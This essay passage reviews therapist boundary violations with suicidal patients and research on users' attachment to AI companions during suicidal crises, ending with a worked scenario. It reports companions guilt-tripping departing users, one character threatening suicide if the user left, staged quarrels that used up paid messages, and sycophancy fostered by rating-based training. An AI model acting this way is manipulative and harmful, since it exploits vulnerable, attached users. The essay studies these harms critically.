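Other researchers have tried to fill these gaps. Pope's review *Sex Between Therapists and Clients* describes studies that included patients who never returned to therapy, and others that used matched comparison groups of therapy patients who had not had sex with a therapist. He concludes that patients who were sexually involved with a therapist had a higher risk of suicide than other groups of patients, but the only rates he gives for suicide attempts and deaths are the same 14% and 1%. There is a strong case that sex with a therapist often does serious harm, but the size of its effect on suicide is uncertain.

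The ban doesn't depend on an exact figure. Pope and Vetter compared it to laws against drunk driving, which are reasonable even though most drunk drivers get home without hurting anyone.

### Trying to rescue a suicidal patient

A suicidal patient can make a therapist feel that breaking the rules is a duty. Glen Gabbard had consulted with, assessed or treated more than 150 therapists who had committed serious boundary violations when he gave a lecture published in Spanish as *Descarríos del tratamiento psicoanalítico con pacientes suicidas* (Gabbard, 2003). In it, he described an analyst in his forties, "Dr N", and his patient "Jenny", a 35-year-old woman who had suffered severe childhood abuse, including incest. In the months before Jenny came to him, Dr N's sister and a close friend had died and his partner had left him.

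About three years into the treatment, Jenny revealed that she was preparing for suicide. Dr N doubled the length of her sessions, moved them to late in the evening and charged her for only half the time. Medication did not help, and she refused to go into hospital or see a consultant. Dr N consulted a senior colleague, who agreed that hospital would probably not help and encouraged him to keep working on her wish to die.

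He then told Jenny that he would do anything to stop her killing herself. She asked to spend a night at his house. When he explained that this would be unethical, she asked whether her life mattered more than his rules. After several weeks he agreed, on condition that they slept in separate beds, but they had sex. The next morning he told her that it had been wrong and they could not go on seeing each other. He later told Gabbard that at least he had saved her from suicide.

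Nobody can know whether he had. But a woman he believed to be in mortal danger had lost her therapist, and he had repeated part of what her father did to her. Gabbard holds the analyst responsible, whatever the patient asked for, and calls such cases disturbingly common among the violations he has seen. Other analysts stopped short of sex but took suicidal patients home, treated them as family, brought them on holiday or described their own troubles to them at length. Gabbard found that these arrangements could also be very destructive.

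He attributes this to "disidentification with the aggressor". The therapist hears how cruelly the patient's parents behaved and becomes determined to prove that he is nothing like them. Ordinary limits, such as ending on time, begin to seem cruel, so he gives them up. He also stops noticing hostility between himself and the patient, because hostility is what the parents showed. Dr N later realised that he had recognised Jenny's malice towards other men but missed it when she directed it at him.

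Gabbard tells this story from the analyst's side, and nobody can check his interpretation of Jenny's unconscious motives, but the sequence of concessions does not depend on it. Each concession made the next harder to refuse, because Dr N had accepted that Jenny's survival depended on what he was willing to give.

A therapist in this position can easily misjudge the danger. If he is trying to keep a patient alive through devotion, any sign that she is still suicidal suggests that his devotion has failed. He may then overlook the sign or respond with more devotion, when he should be reassessing the risk and bringing in other people. He also has a personal stake in her answer when he asks how she is, as in the case of Dr N, who recognised that he could not bear another death.

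Therapists may also hate suicidal patients, who frighten them and reject their help. John Maltsberger and Dan Buie described this in a 1974 paper, *Countertransference Hate in the Treatment of Suicidal Patients*. Drawing on their work, Gabbard warns that therapists who deny their hatred may act on it without realising. They may forget appointments, for example, and one analyst didn't tell a patient about his holiday until the day before he left. The patient may take this as a sign that the therapist wants to be rid of them.

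Therapists can also absorb a patient's despair. *Psychotherapy with Suicidal Patients* (2019), by the Boston Suicide Study Group, describes "countertransference hopelessness", in which a therapist worn down by months of a patient's suffering starts to believe, as the patient does, that nothing can help. The patient may sense this and feel more alone. The group recommends consulting a colleague, who can help the therapist regain some balance.

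The broadest evidence on what goes wrong comes from *Problems in Psychotherapy With Suicidal Patients* (Hendin et al., 2006), a study of 36 patients who died by suicide during treatment. Their therapists completed questionnaires, wrote detailed case histories and discussed them at a workshop. In 17 cases the therapist let the patient or a relative control the treatment. Three of these patients set conditions for staying alive, and each therapist tried to help meet them. One man said he would kill himself unless he opened a business within six months, so his therapist spent several sessions planning how to persuade the man's parents to pay for it.

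In 11 cases the therapist's anxiety about suicide interfered with the treatment. Five therapists each suggested hospital to a patient in immediate danger but left the decision to the patient, who refused. Anxiety could also make staff coercive. One team forced a patient to sign a promise to stop harming himself, and he later told a staff member that his compliance had been an act.

Another therapist suspected that a patient was drinking more than she admitted but did not ask about it, believing that the patient needed her support and approval. The therapist was not also the patient's friend or lover, yet her wish to be supportive still kept her from asking an important question. Friendship would probably have made it harder to ask.

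Hendin and colleagues warn against judging these therapists with hindsight. The deaths may not have been preventable, and the study had no comparison group of suicidal patients who survived, whose therapists may have made the same mistakes just as often. The study still gives detailed examples of how the fear of losing a patient can make a therapist avoid confrontation. When a patient sets conditions for living, Hendin and colleagues advise exploring what the patient is trying to communicate, which they think is more likely to work than helping to meet unrealistic demands.

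Consultation is the usual safeguard, but it did not prevent Dr N's mistake. The Psychiatric Times article *Prevention of Boundary Violations* points out that therapists can choose a consultant who will agree with them, or can withhold the important facts. One therapist who was regularly having sex with a patient told his consultant only that he was struggling with countertransference. The article advises therapists to disclose whatever they most want to keep from a consultant.

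### Critics of boundary theory

The psychologist Arnold Lazarus argued in 1994 that therapists were withholding ordinary kindness for fear of lawsuits. He called the slippery slope argument "an extreme form of syllogistic reasoning" and considered putting legal caution ahead of humane treatment one of the worst ethical failures. Zur (2004) developed this criticism in *Do Boundaries In Therapy Protect Or Harm?*, arguing that home visits, small gifts and some self-disclosure can strengthen the bond between therapist and patient, which he regarded as the best predictor of a good result. In small communities, such as military bases or religious congregations, people may trust a therapist because they already know them.

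Zur also thought that rigid boundaries could make exploitation easier, because abuse tends to happen in isolation. The same concern applies to a companion that becomes a user's only confidant. Although Zur was a leading critic of strict boundaries, he opposed all sexual relationships with patients and warned about conflicts of interest. He also generally advised against boundary crossings with some of the patients most likely to be in crisis, namely those who were acutely paranoid or had borderline personality disorder, a condition that involves unstable emotions and relationships and often suicidal behaviour.

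The psychiatrist Jerome Kroll made the best statistical objection to the claim that small boundary crossings usually lead to sexual misconduct. In *Boundary Violations*, Kroll (2001) accepted that misconduct usually begins with smaller steps, but pointed out that this is weak evidence of where such steps usually lead. That depends on how many therapists take them and never exploit anyone, which can be roughly estimated for self-disclosure. In one survey, almost 70% of psychologists used self-disclosure at least sometimes, and pooled national surveys suggest that about 4.4% of therapists have had sex with a patient. At those rates, about 700 of every 1,000 therapists would disclose things about themselves, and 44 would have had sex with a patient. Even if all 44 were among the 700, about 94% of the therapists who disclosed would never have had sex with a patient.

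Kroll also argued that many supposed boundaries reflect the habits of one school of therapy at one time. Analysts once saw patients in their own homes, and hospital psychiatrists lived where patients could watch them with their families. He described a patient stranded by a snowstorm at her therapist's home, where his children invited her to stay for dinner. The therapist feared that this would ruin the treatment, but the patient found the family reassuringly ordinary and stopped pressing him for personal information. Kroll acknowledged that such stories prove little, since his opponents could match each one with a story of disaster.

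In a study by Constance Dalenberg, trauma patients reported much more distress when a therapist rejected a request for disclosure or non-sexual touch without explanation than when the therapist agreed to it within limits or gave an honest reason for the decision. These were the patients' own accounts, and transference may have affected them. Still, they suggest that an abrupt refusal can hurt, which matters for an AI companion that suddenly replaces affection with a standard crisis message.

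Gutheil and Gabbard had already accepted part of this criticism in their 1998 paper, where they complained of an overreaction. One patient had reported her doctor to a licensing board because he phoned to check on her after she had sobbed in his office. Another board had judged a case manager by the standards of psychoanalysis, even though the job included taking patients to appointments. Gutheil and Gabbard asked boards to consider context and stop using lists of forbidden acts.

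They did not abandon the idea of a slippery slope. Gabbard had replied to Lazarus in 1994 that a gradual erosion of boundaries comes before sex in the vast majority of cases. Kroll agreed but denied that this justified strict rules for everyone. The two positions are compatible if therapists use the slippery slope as a warning about their own conduct. A hug or a late session is weak evidence against a therapist, but a therapist who notices that sessions are getting longer, fees are getting lower and details are getting harder to tell a colleague has good reason to stop and ask for help.

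### What depends on a human therapist

Pope and Vetter's figures concern sex between two people, one of whom had professional power over the other, so they don't provide a basis for estimating the harm from a sexual or romantic conversation with an AI companion. The last steps of the slope also depend on a therapist's own desires.

The findings on rescue apply to more than sexual violations. Dr N's judgement was failing before Jenny came to his house, and the therapists in Hendin's study had no second role. They all had a strong need to keep a patient's goodwill, or to keep the patient alive, which made it hard to refuse or confront the patient. A second role as friend or partner would probably strengthen that need. This is a reasonable inference from case histories, but no study has compared suicidal patients whose helpers had a second role with those whose helpers did not.

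Countertransference in the full sense requires someone with feelings and a past. A language model has never lost a relative and does not fear being sued, so it may avoid some of the panic, exhaustion and resentment that distort human judgement. But it could still make the same concessions if its training or instructions favour agreement and affection. For example, it may avoid an unwelcome question much as an anxious therapist would. Some clinicians also treat their own unease as useful information about the patient, and a model has no such feeling to discuss with a colleague.

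Transference, by contrast, may arise from the user alone. *Contextual Variability in Personality From Significant–Other Knowledge and Relational Selves* (2016) describes it as a part of everyday life, in which something about a new acquaintance reminds us of an important person from our past and shapes what we expect. If so, a companion's tone or phrasing could have the same effect, as part of the attachment that some users form. *Like I'm Talking to a Real Person* (2021), which considers transference in AI-based psychotherapy, stresses that a human therapist has to recognise it and work with it. A companion that simply plays the part the user assigns to it does not recognise the transference or work with it.

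Freud warned analysts against the compromise of declaring love to a patient without expressing it physically. He feared that a patient who saw through the pretence would stop trusting the analyst about anything else. His objection also applies to a romantic AI companion, which declares love without physical expression. Some users know that the declarations come from software and value them anyway, so they may not feel deceived. If a user does believe them, a crisis is a dangerous time to start doubting, because the companion may be urging them to call for help.

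## How attachment to an AI companion changes a crisis

Someone who tells an AI companion about suicidal thoughts may have talked to it every day for months, and may love it. That attachment can affect what the person reveals, whose advice they accept and what they are afraid of losing. Researchers know a fair amount about how people become attached to companions and how companies benefit, but much less about what attachment does during a suicidal crisis, so some of its effects have to be inferred.

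### How people become attached

Psychologists often explain closeness with the intimacy process model, in which one person reveals something personal and feels closer to the other if the reply shows understanding, validation and care. Smith and colleagues found evidence that both steps can happen with a chatbot. In one experiment, people told a secret to either a human or a chatbot, and the secrets were equally intimate. In another, people compared replies to short accounts of good and bad experiences, and rated a GPT model's replies as more compassionate than those from trained crisis-line responders.

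A chatbot can also seem to confide in the user. In a three-week experiment, a chatbot that revealed more about itself led people to reveal more in return and to feel closer to it. The disclosures were fictional, because a chatbot has no childhood or private fears to describe.

Memory and constant agreement strengthen the effect. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion as young adults, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. One woman's companion would suddenly bring up a small detail she had mentioned days or more earlier, which made her feel it cared about her. Another woman kept taking her problems to a companion that reliably sided with her against her boyfriend.

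Sometimes the software initiated the romance. A general assistant wrote one participant an essay on a topic they had been discussing and ended it by thanking "my human partner". When she asked what it had just written, it asked whether she would be willing, and she said yes.

People can feel this way even when they know they are talking to software. Smith and colleagues describe a model in which people first react automatically to humanlike language and only afterwards reflect that it comes from a machine, which can weaken the sense of connection. Lonely people may skip this reflection. If so, someone who is both lonely and suicidal may be especially likely to respond to an AI companion as they would to a person.

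Many people who try an AI companion never become attached to it. In a two-week study of new Replika users, the average conversation fell from 20 minutes on the first day to about ten minutes from the third day onwards.

Transference, in which feelings from earlier relationships shape a new one, explains only some of the attachment. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a woman who, when her companion expressed care for her, answered that it sometimes didn't seem to care whether she came back. A therapist might wonder whether she expected to be abandoned because someone had abandoned her before. But she also remembered that the companion used to give her poems and gifts and had stopped, so she may have noticed a change in the product. A therapist could help her work out which it was, whereas the companion just produces its next reply.

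The concept also fits badly because a romantic companion, unlike Freud's analyst, encourages the user's love. A user who says "I love you" back to it is partly responding as people ordinarily do when they hear those words.

### Evidence on loneliness and dependence

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The trial had nine groups, which combined three ways of talking (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with three kinds of topic (set personal topics, set impersonal topics or anything the participant liked).

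Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and they saw less of other people. This was true after the researchers adjusted for how lonely, dependent and sociable participants had been at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, so a bad month could have led to both the loneliness and the long conversations. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Since every group used a chatbot, the trial cannot show whether ChatGPT caused either change.

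The comparisons between randomly assigned groups are more reliable, and they cast some doubt on the idea that confiding in a chatbot creates dependence. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who could talk about anything. Among heavy users, impersonal conversation was associated with greater dependence.

The trial probably provides little evidence about people who love their companions, though. Participants talked for just over five minutes a day on average, and nearly three-quarters had never used a companion app. After the first week, their average score for emotional dependence was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. Those who came to see ChatGPT as a friend tended to be more dependent, but the researchers asked about friendship only at the end, so it is unclear which came first.

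Evidence about strongly attached users comes mainly from what they write. In *My Boyfriend is AI*, Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify 1,506 top-ranked posts from a Reddit community for people with AI partners. About 9.5% of the posts described emotional dependence or addiction, and 4.2% credited a companion with helping the user through a crisis. A quarter described a clear overall benefit, and 3% described clear harm. These are percentages of posts, not people, and a second language model agreed only moderately with the classifications. The most popular posts in a supportive community are also likely to favour happy experiences.

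One person in this community relied on a companion to prevent suicide and self-harm. They had confided in people before an earlier suicide attempt and felt abandoned by them. Pataranutaporn and colleagues count this among the most severe cases they found because the companion had replaced crisis help. By the user's own account, the companion helped when people had not. Both descriptions may be accurate, but the person would still be relying on a product that its maker could change at any time.

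Other posts show how much such a change can hurt. About one in six discussions concerned model updates and the loss of a companion's familiar personality. One user described a week without access as crushing, and another felt panic at the thought of losing a companion. For someone already suicidal, an update or a suspended account could therefore add a serious loss to their other problems.

Nguyen and colleagues had better access to what people say to companions, because they analysed 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. They excluded conversations that consisted only of role-play. Five researchers looked for 14 behaviours they considered relevant to emotional overreliance, and found at least one in 63.2% of the conversations.

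That figure is less alarming than it sounds. The most widespread behaviour, treating the AI as a genuine companion, included asking a character about its life as a spy. The researchers found emotional dependence in 16 conversations, or 14%. Only about a tenth of users' messages showed any of the 14 behaviours, and five conversations accounted for most of those messages. Dependence seems to be concentrated in a few intense relationships.

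The researchers also found harm linked to the relationship in 12 conversations (10.5%). These ranged from a brief chat that soured over mismatched humour to conversations with a woman who said she had nothing left to live for. Nguyen and colleagues do not claim that reliance caused the harm. Their method would also miss harm that users never wrote about.

### The objection that a machine has no needs

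Therapists who exploit patients usually want something from them, such as sex, money, admiration or relief from their own fears. A language model has no such needs, but that may not stop a companion from exploiting users or make attachment to it safer than a patient's attachment to a therapist.

Users often feel that an AI companion has needs, and these invented needs can take as much of their time and worry as real ones. In 2024, Linnea Laestadius and colleagues published a study of mental health harms among people who had become emotionally dependent on Replika. Some felt that the chatbot had needs and emotions they must attend to. Replika has changed a great deal since the period they studied, but Chen and Hiniker's participants described similar experiences. One man told his companion that he was tired of studying. It replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it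 once his life improved, and he began to reassure it. A woman had to swear repeatedly that she loved her companion.

The objection also overlooks that training can teach a model to please users without the model wanting anything from them. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) explains why training can favour agreeable answers. Developers ask people to rate a model's replies, then adjust the model to produce more of the kind people rate highly. People tend to prefer information that supports what they already believe, so a reply that validates them can score better than one that challenges them. The ratings reflect whether a reply pleased someone at the time, which is a poor measure of whether it did them any good.

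If this explanation is correct, general assistants will encourage attachment too. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) tested four models with 368 messages like those attached users send, including declarations of love and accounts of loneliness. Another model judged whether each reply encouraged the bond or set limits, for example by directing the user to other people. All four models encouraged the bond more often than they set limits. Google's Gemma-3 encouraged it most often and Microsoft's Phi-4 least often, with OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in between.

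Kaffee and colleagues conclude that models set fewer limits when users are more vulnerable, but their results for individual models are more mixed. When messages were about topics such as grief, loneliness or mental health, Claude and Gemma-3 set the fewest limits, while o3-mini and Phi-4 set more. Each test consisted of a single message and reply, and developers have since released newer models.

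The scoring is also poorly suited to judging responses to a crisis. Kaffee and colleagues count follow-up questions as a way of retaining the user, but a crisis responder has to ask them, so a model that responded well to suicidal thoughts could score badly.

The objection that an AI companion has no needs is right about the language model, but the company that runs it needs revenue. Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, advertising and in-app purchases, and most of these bring in more when people stay longer. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants had a companion that would act angry and block her. Winning it back used up her free daily messages, and she then had to pay for more. The company may not have planned these quarrels, but it had a financial reason not to prevent them.

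### What happens when a user says goodbye

The conflict between a company's interest and a user's wishes is easiest to see when the user tries to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o pose as a user on six popular companion apps and say goodbye after four exchanges. They found emotional manipulation in 37% of the replies to 1,200 farewells. Some replies tried to make the user feel guilty, for example by asking "You're leaving already?" Others hinted at something the user would miss, or described holding the user back.

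Many real users close the app without saying goodbye. In records from three chatbots, De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations. The share rose with the number of messages and passed half in some of the longest conversations. The people who talk most, who are probably also the most attached, therefore give an app the most opportunities to respond this way.

The researchers then tried the same tactics in experiments with 3,300 American adults. Manipulative replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. The replies also made them feel manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app, especially when the wording was needy or coercive. Companies that want to keep their users therefore have some commercial reason to avoid these tactics. However, the participants had no long relationship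 with the chatbot, and someone who loves a companion may be more willing to forgive such replies.

De Freitas and colleagues did not simulate users in crisis, so the effects on such users are an inference. A companion that uses guilt to delay a goodbye might keep a suicidal user from phoning a sister or going to sleep. A crisis counsellor may also ask someone to stay on the line, but does so to keep the person safe until other help is available.

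Ending the relationship can be harder than ending a conversation. One woman in Chen and Hiniker's study decided to delete her companion after her exams because she no longer needed its support, but their farewell conversation made her doubt the decision. Another wanted to leave a Character.AI character that had become insulting and possessive. It begged her not to go and threatened suicide if she did. She knew it was not a real person but was still badly frightened, and she has been afraid to try another AI relationship since.

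Chen and Hiniker see such behaviour as part of a design that keeps users from leaving, but interviews with users cannot establish what a company intended. A user had created this character from a book in which he has a mental illness, so the model may instead have been playing that role. Whatever the cause, the threat made the woman a crisis responder to her own companion, responsible for preventing a suicide by staying. Dr N had felt the same pressure. Such a threat would be especially dangerous for a user who was suicidal herself.

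### Effects on a crisis

Attachment could help someone like the woman in the earlier example, who had talked to her companion every night for eight months. She might tell it about suicidal thoughts sooner, and in more detail, than she would tell a doctor. The experiment on secrets gives this some indirect support, although people were no more open with the chatbot than with a human. Individual accounts also describe people who have told an AI about suicidal thoughts they kept from everyone else. None of this evidence compares attached users with other users, so the idea that attachment itself leads to earlier disclosure is an inference.

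She might also be more willing to take advice from a companion she trusts. In 22 of the 114 conversations that Nguyen and colleagues analysed, users treated the AI's personal advice as credible. One woman followed her companion's suggestion to talk to other people about her problems, and said it had helped. Another, whose companion had encouraged her to see a doctor if her health got worse, told it that it had helped keep her alive. None of these studies measured whether users accept a referral more readily from a companion than from a stranger.

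The same trust could make a referral painful. If a companion has promised for eight months that it will always be there, and then responds to suicidal thoughts with a phone number, the user may feel that it is sending her away. The closest evidence concerns rejected affection. One member of the Reddit community had been "happily married" to an AI for ten months when it rejected her expression of feeling for the first time, and she could not stop crying. She blamed a change to the model. Some crisis referrals would probably cause a similar reaction, but that is also an inference.

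A referral can also hurt for practical reasons. When a companion encouraged one woman in Nguyen and colleagues' study to see a therapist, she replied that she did not want to go on living as she was and could not afford therapy. She did not describe the suggestion as a rejection, but it reminded her that she could not get that help, and a more affectionate tone would not have changed that.

Users may also hide suicidal thoughts to protect the relationship. Someone who has noticed that certain words bring a standard crisis message, or a sudden change in the companion's manner, can learn to avoid those words. Chen and Hiniker's interviews include a milder example of concealment, in which a woman was avoiding a quarrel. Her companion acted jealous when she mentioned her boyfriend, so she began to call him her best friend, and it responded a little more positively. The studies discussed here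 did not measure how often users conceal suicidal thoughts. If many do, much of the benefit of openness would be lost, because the companion would receive a great deal of personal information but not the facts needed to judge the danger.

A user might also believe she is already being treated. Bélisle-Pipon (2026), in *Fatal deception*, calls this a therapeutic misconception, in which people misunderstand what a chatbot is for, overestimate its ability to treat them and underestimate its limits. The conversation may resemble therapy enough to make this mistake easy, since the user describes her troubles, the companion remembers them, and she feels better afterwards. But there may be no clinician who reviews her risk or notices if she stops replying.

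Bélisle-Pipon's evidence is seven lawsuits filed against OpenAI in 2025. No court had ruled on their allegations when the article appeared. One complaint alleges that a man who later died had expected his messages to trigger human review. All seven complaints cite earlier work that Bélisle-Pipon co-wrote, and lawyers selected the cases, so the lawsuits can illustrate the misconception but can't show how common it is.

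Two of the 12 people in Nguyen and colleagues' harm cases used a character named Psychologist as a therapist and adviser. That alone does not prove they misunderstood what it could do, because people can find such a character useful and still know its limits. To measure this kind of misunderstanding, researchers would need to ask users what they expect a companion to do in an emergency and compare the answers with what it does. The misunderstanding matters most for users who put off finding a therapist because they think they already have one.

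## Where the two roles collide in a crisis conversation

Dana is an invented user who has talked to an AI companion for two hours a night for eight months and thinks of it as her partner. One night she thanks it for everything, writes that this is their last talk and asks it to tell no one. In recent weeks she has told it she is sleeping badly and has stopped seeing friends. She often mentions a sister who lives nearby.

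Dana is writing to a partner, but she may need a crisis responder. The table compares what a person in each role would tend to do at each stage of the conversation.

| Stage | A partner | A crisis responder | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Takes the message as being about the relationship | Considers that it may be about suicide | Small |
| Listening | Gives her time and attention | Does the same | None |
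| Asking directly | Hopes for reassurance | Asks plainly about suicide | Small |
| Judging danger | Takes her word | Asks about plans, intent and means | Moderate |
| Contradicting hopeless beliefs | Takes her side | Questions the belief but not the pain | Moderate |
| The secret | Keeps it | Refuses to promise | Serious |
| Bringing in others | Tries to be enough for her | Finds people who can reach her | Serious if she refuses |
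| Following up | Carries on as before | Checks on her, then steps back | Serious |

### Noticing and listening

Dana's message may mean that she is planning suicide or that she is about to delete the app. A companion that treats it as a break-up may plead with her to stay, as some apps did when simulated users said goodbye in a study by De Freitas and colleagues. A crisis responder would consider both possibilities.

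Closeness can make a suicidal crisis harder to recognise. *Recognising and responding to suicidal crisis within family and social networks* (Owens, Owen and colleagues, 2011) draws on interviews with 31 relatives, partners, friends and colleagues of 14 people aged 18 to 34 who had died by suicide in England and Wales. Looking back, nearly all could name warning signs, but at the time they had also seen what the researchers call "countersigns", such as jokes, ordinary days at work and plans for the future. One mother had got used to small changes. One man had heard his partner talk repeatedly of suicide but believed her when she said she would not do it, because he felt that loving her meant trusting her.

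The study shows how closeness can hide danger, but not how often it does. Bereaved people search their memories for clues they missed, and the study included no comparison with crises that people survived.

A companion with a good memory could compare Dana's message tonight with those she sent two months ago. It also has no reason to ignore worrying signs, unlike one woman in the study who suppressed her fears so that she could stay positive for her children. But it knows only what Dana types, so it cannot tell that her voice is flat or that she has not eaten.

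Dana's hint is valuable because half of suicide deaths occur without the person having told anyone, according to *The role of perceived burdensomeness and thwarted belongingness in suicide disclosure likelihood*. A good reply would thank her for saying something, tell her that "last talk" sounds worrying and give her room to explain. A partner and a responder would do much the same at this stage. Volunteers at Samaritans, a British and Irish helpline, aim to listen without judging callers or telling them what to do, according to *Contact a Samaritan*. A companion that can listen for hours without getting tired or impatient has an advantage here.

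### Asking directly

Someone who loves Dana might avoid the word "suicide" for fear of putting the idea into her head. Researchers have tested that fear repeatedly and found little to support it. *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* (Blades, Stritzke and colleagues, 2018) pooled 18 studies in which people answered questions about suicide or saw related material. Suicidal thoughts fell very slightly afterwards (a standardised difference of 0.13), and the odds of suicidal behaviour were about 29% lower. If 10 in 100 people would otherwise have gone on to suicidal behaviour, that reduction would mean about 7 in 100.

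The evidence that asking people about suicide does no harm is stronger than the evidence that it helps. People who are low when a study begins often feel better later anyway, so a fall in suicidal thoughts during the study does not prove that the questions helped. In *What's the harm in asking?*, Cappelli, Polihronis and Cloutier pooled eight studies that compared people who were asked with people who were not. They found no significant effect in either direction on suicidal thoughts and behaviour, self-harm or distress, and called for more high-quality trials. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2018), a meta-analysis of 13 articles, also found no significant harm.

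One randomised trial of general practice patients, which Shaughnessy summarises, shows how much remains uncertain. Weeks of low mood are common among these patients, and 28.0% of one group and 24.1% of the other later reported feeling that life was not worth living. The difference was not significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect a rise of about 50% in suicidal thoughts, so it could have missed a smaller one. These studies also tested questions from researchers and clinicians, not from a romantic companion, although it is hard to see why hearing the question from a companion would be dangerous.

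How a question about suicide is worded matters more than the decision to ask it. *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?* (McCabe, Sterno and colleagues, 2017) examined video recordings of British psychiatrists with their patients. Of 83 questions about suicidal thoughts, 75% were worded towards a no, as in "You don't have thoughts of harming yourself?" Patients answered no to 66% of these, but to only 43% of questions worded towards a yes. The psychiatrists chose their own wording, so part of the gap may reflect what they already knew about the patient. Still, an anxious partner would write "You're not thinking of doing anything silly, are you?", and that wording makes suicidal thoughts harder to admit.

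About a quarter of the patients told a story instead of answering yes or no, usually because they were ambivalent. The psychiatrists then tended to press them for a one-word answer. A companion used to long conversations might do better by letting Dana tell the story and then returning to the question.

In the United States, the *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires counsellors to ask about suicide in every conversation. Its supplementary guide, *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, recommends asking within about five minutes, or five to seven messages. Counsellors must find out whether the person has thought about suicide in the past few days and whether they have done anything to harm themselves that day. The suggested wording of the first question includes "any", which McCabe and colleagues found makes people more likely to answer no, but counsellors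 may rephrase the question.

*Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses* reports that language models judging patients' need for support from their own written accounts tended to miss suicidality until researchers added an explicit question about it. A system that has read months of a user's messages may therefore still need to ask about suicide directly.

A close relationship also doesn't guarantee that people will volunteer the information. Spears, Shin and Cha (2025), in *Characterizing Silence*, surveyed 154 American teenagers with a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour, 28% of whom had told no relative or friend. That figure is a poor guide to teenagers in general, because the study excluded anyone who had told everyone or had nobody to tell. Surprisingly, those who had told no one felt closer to their main confidant than the others did, perhaps because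 they had more to lose.

Dana's companion should therefore ask, "Are you thinking about killing yourself?" A partner can ask this affectionately, and doing so isn't disloyal. The two roles conflict only if the companion prioritizes keeping the conversation pleasant over getting an answer.

### Judging the danger

Suppose Dana answers that she is thinking about suicide and has decided how, but does not know whether it will be tonight. She has moved from ideation to planning. A 988 counsellor would now explore her desire to die, her intent, her capability to act, and the "buffers" that protect her, such as people she can turn to. The counsellor would treat the risk as imminent if she seemed likely to act very soon unless someone intervened.

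Some of this goes against a partner's instincts. If Dana says she will be fine until morning, a partner may want to believe her, but a responder would ask how she knows and whether the means are within reach. For *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 American therapists, who said they normally avoid telling clients what to do but switch in an emergency to a "crisis mode" of blunt questions and firm instructions. One therapist would not rely on a client's promise to go to hospital, and would stay on the phone until the client had reached help.

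Companion companies have resisted such a change of manner. In May 2024 Alex Cardinell, chief executive of the companion app Nomi, told two journalists that a Nomi should stay in character if a user mentioned self-harm and avoid "corporate-speak". Hepburn's *Mental Health Tech Expert Says AI Can Help People* reports that one of them, Casey Newton, found this absurd and said the company should step in with resources. Cardinell was right that a sudden official tone can hurt. But a persona can keep its name and warmth while it asks about plans for self-harm and gives a crisis number, so staying in character is no reason to omit either. Newton's objection applies more strongly to letting the character decide whether to take those steps.

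The companion could not predict what Dana will do even with a perfect set of questions. AusDoc's *Landmark study shakes long-held view on risks of suicide ideation* describes an Australian study which found that almost no one who tells a doctor about suicidal thoughts goes on to die by suicide, yet most people who die by suicide have denied having such thoughts. Intent also varies from hour to hour. The companion should therefore use the questions mainly to decide what to do next, and ask them again later in the night.

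A 988 counsellor who is unsure can consult a supervisor at any hour, as the Lifeline's policy requires. The companion would lack that backup even if it changed its tone.

### Contradicting hopeless beliefs

Dana writes that her sister would be better off without her and that the companion is the only one who understands. The belief that one is a burden is associated with a higher risk of suicide, so a responder would address what Dana said about her sister.

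In Hepburn's *You, Me and Your AI Chatbot*, the therapist Rachel Wood describes friction as a normal part of good relationships, which people strengthen by working through it. On her account, a partner who feels it would be unkind to contradict Dana tonight misunderstands closeness, and one who only agrees with Dana is not being a very good partner. If she is right, the roles of companion and crisis responder conflict much less than they seem to.

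Responders also disagree about how far to argue. Samaritans tell callers that "our advice or opinions are not important" and leave decisions to them. Their volunteers would ask Dana why she thinks her sister would be better off, without insisting that she is wrong. People contemplating suicide are often torn between wanting to live and wanting to die, so a listener can ask Dana about the part of her that chose to write tonight.

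The companion's memory could help. The therapists in Scholich and colleagues' study disliked stock phrases such as "there are many reasons to stick around". A companion could instead remind Dana that her sister drove across town when she was ill last month, and ask what her sister would say if she read this conversation. It must not invent such a memory, and it should not offer itself as a reason to live. Saying "Stay for me" would make Dana responsible for the feelings of a character that has none, and would repeat the pressure that some users already feel from their companions.

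Her claim that only the companion understands her is harder to answer. Ideally, the companion would say that it is glad she can talk to it but that it cannot be all she has. However, one careful sentence during a crisis may not undo eight months of messages that implied it could be.

### Keeping or breaking the secret

Dana has asked the companion to tell no one. One man in Owens and colleagues' study made a similar promise to his partner, agreeing not to speak to her mother. He kept it partly because he feared that breaking it would set off a crisis, and after she died he regretted keeping it. Some friends in the study also stayed silent because someone might have lost a job if they had told an employer. Owens and colleagues point out that a confiding relationship generally protects against suicide, but that a sole confidant sworn to secrecy carries an almost unbearable burden.

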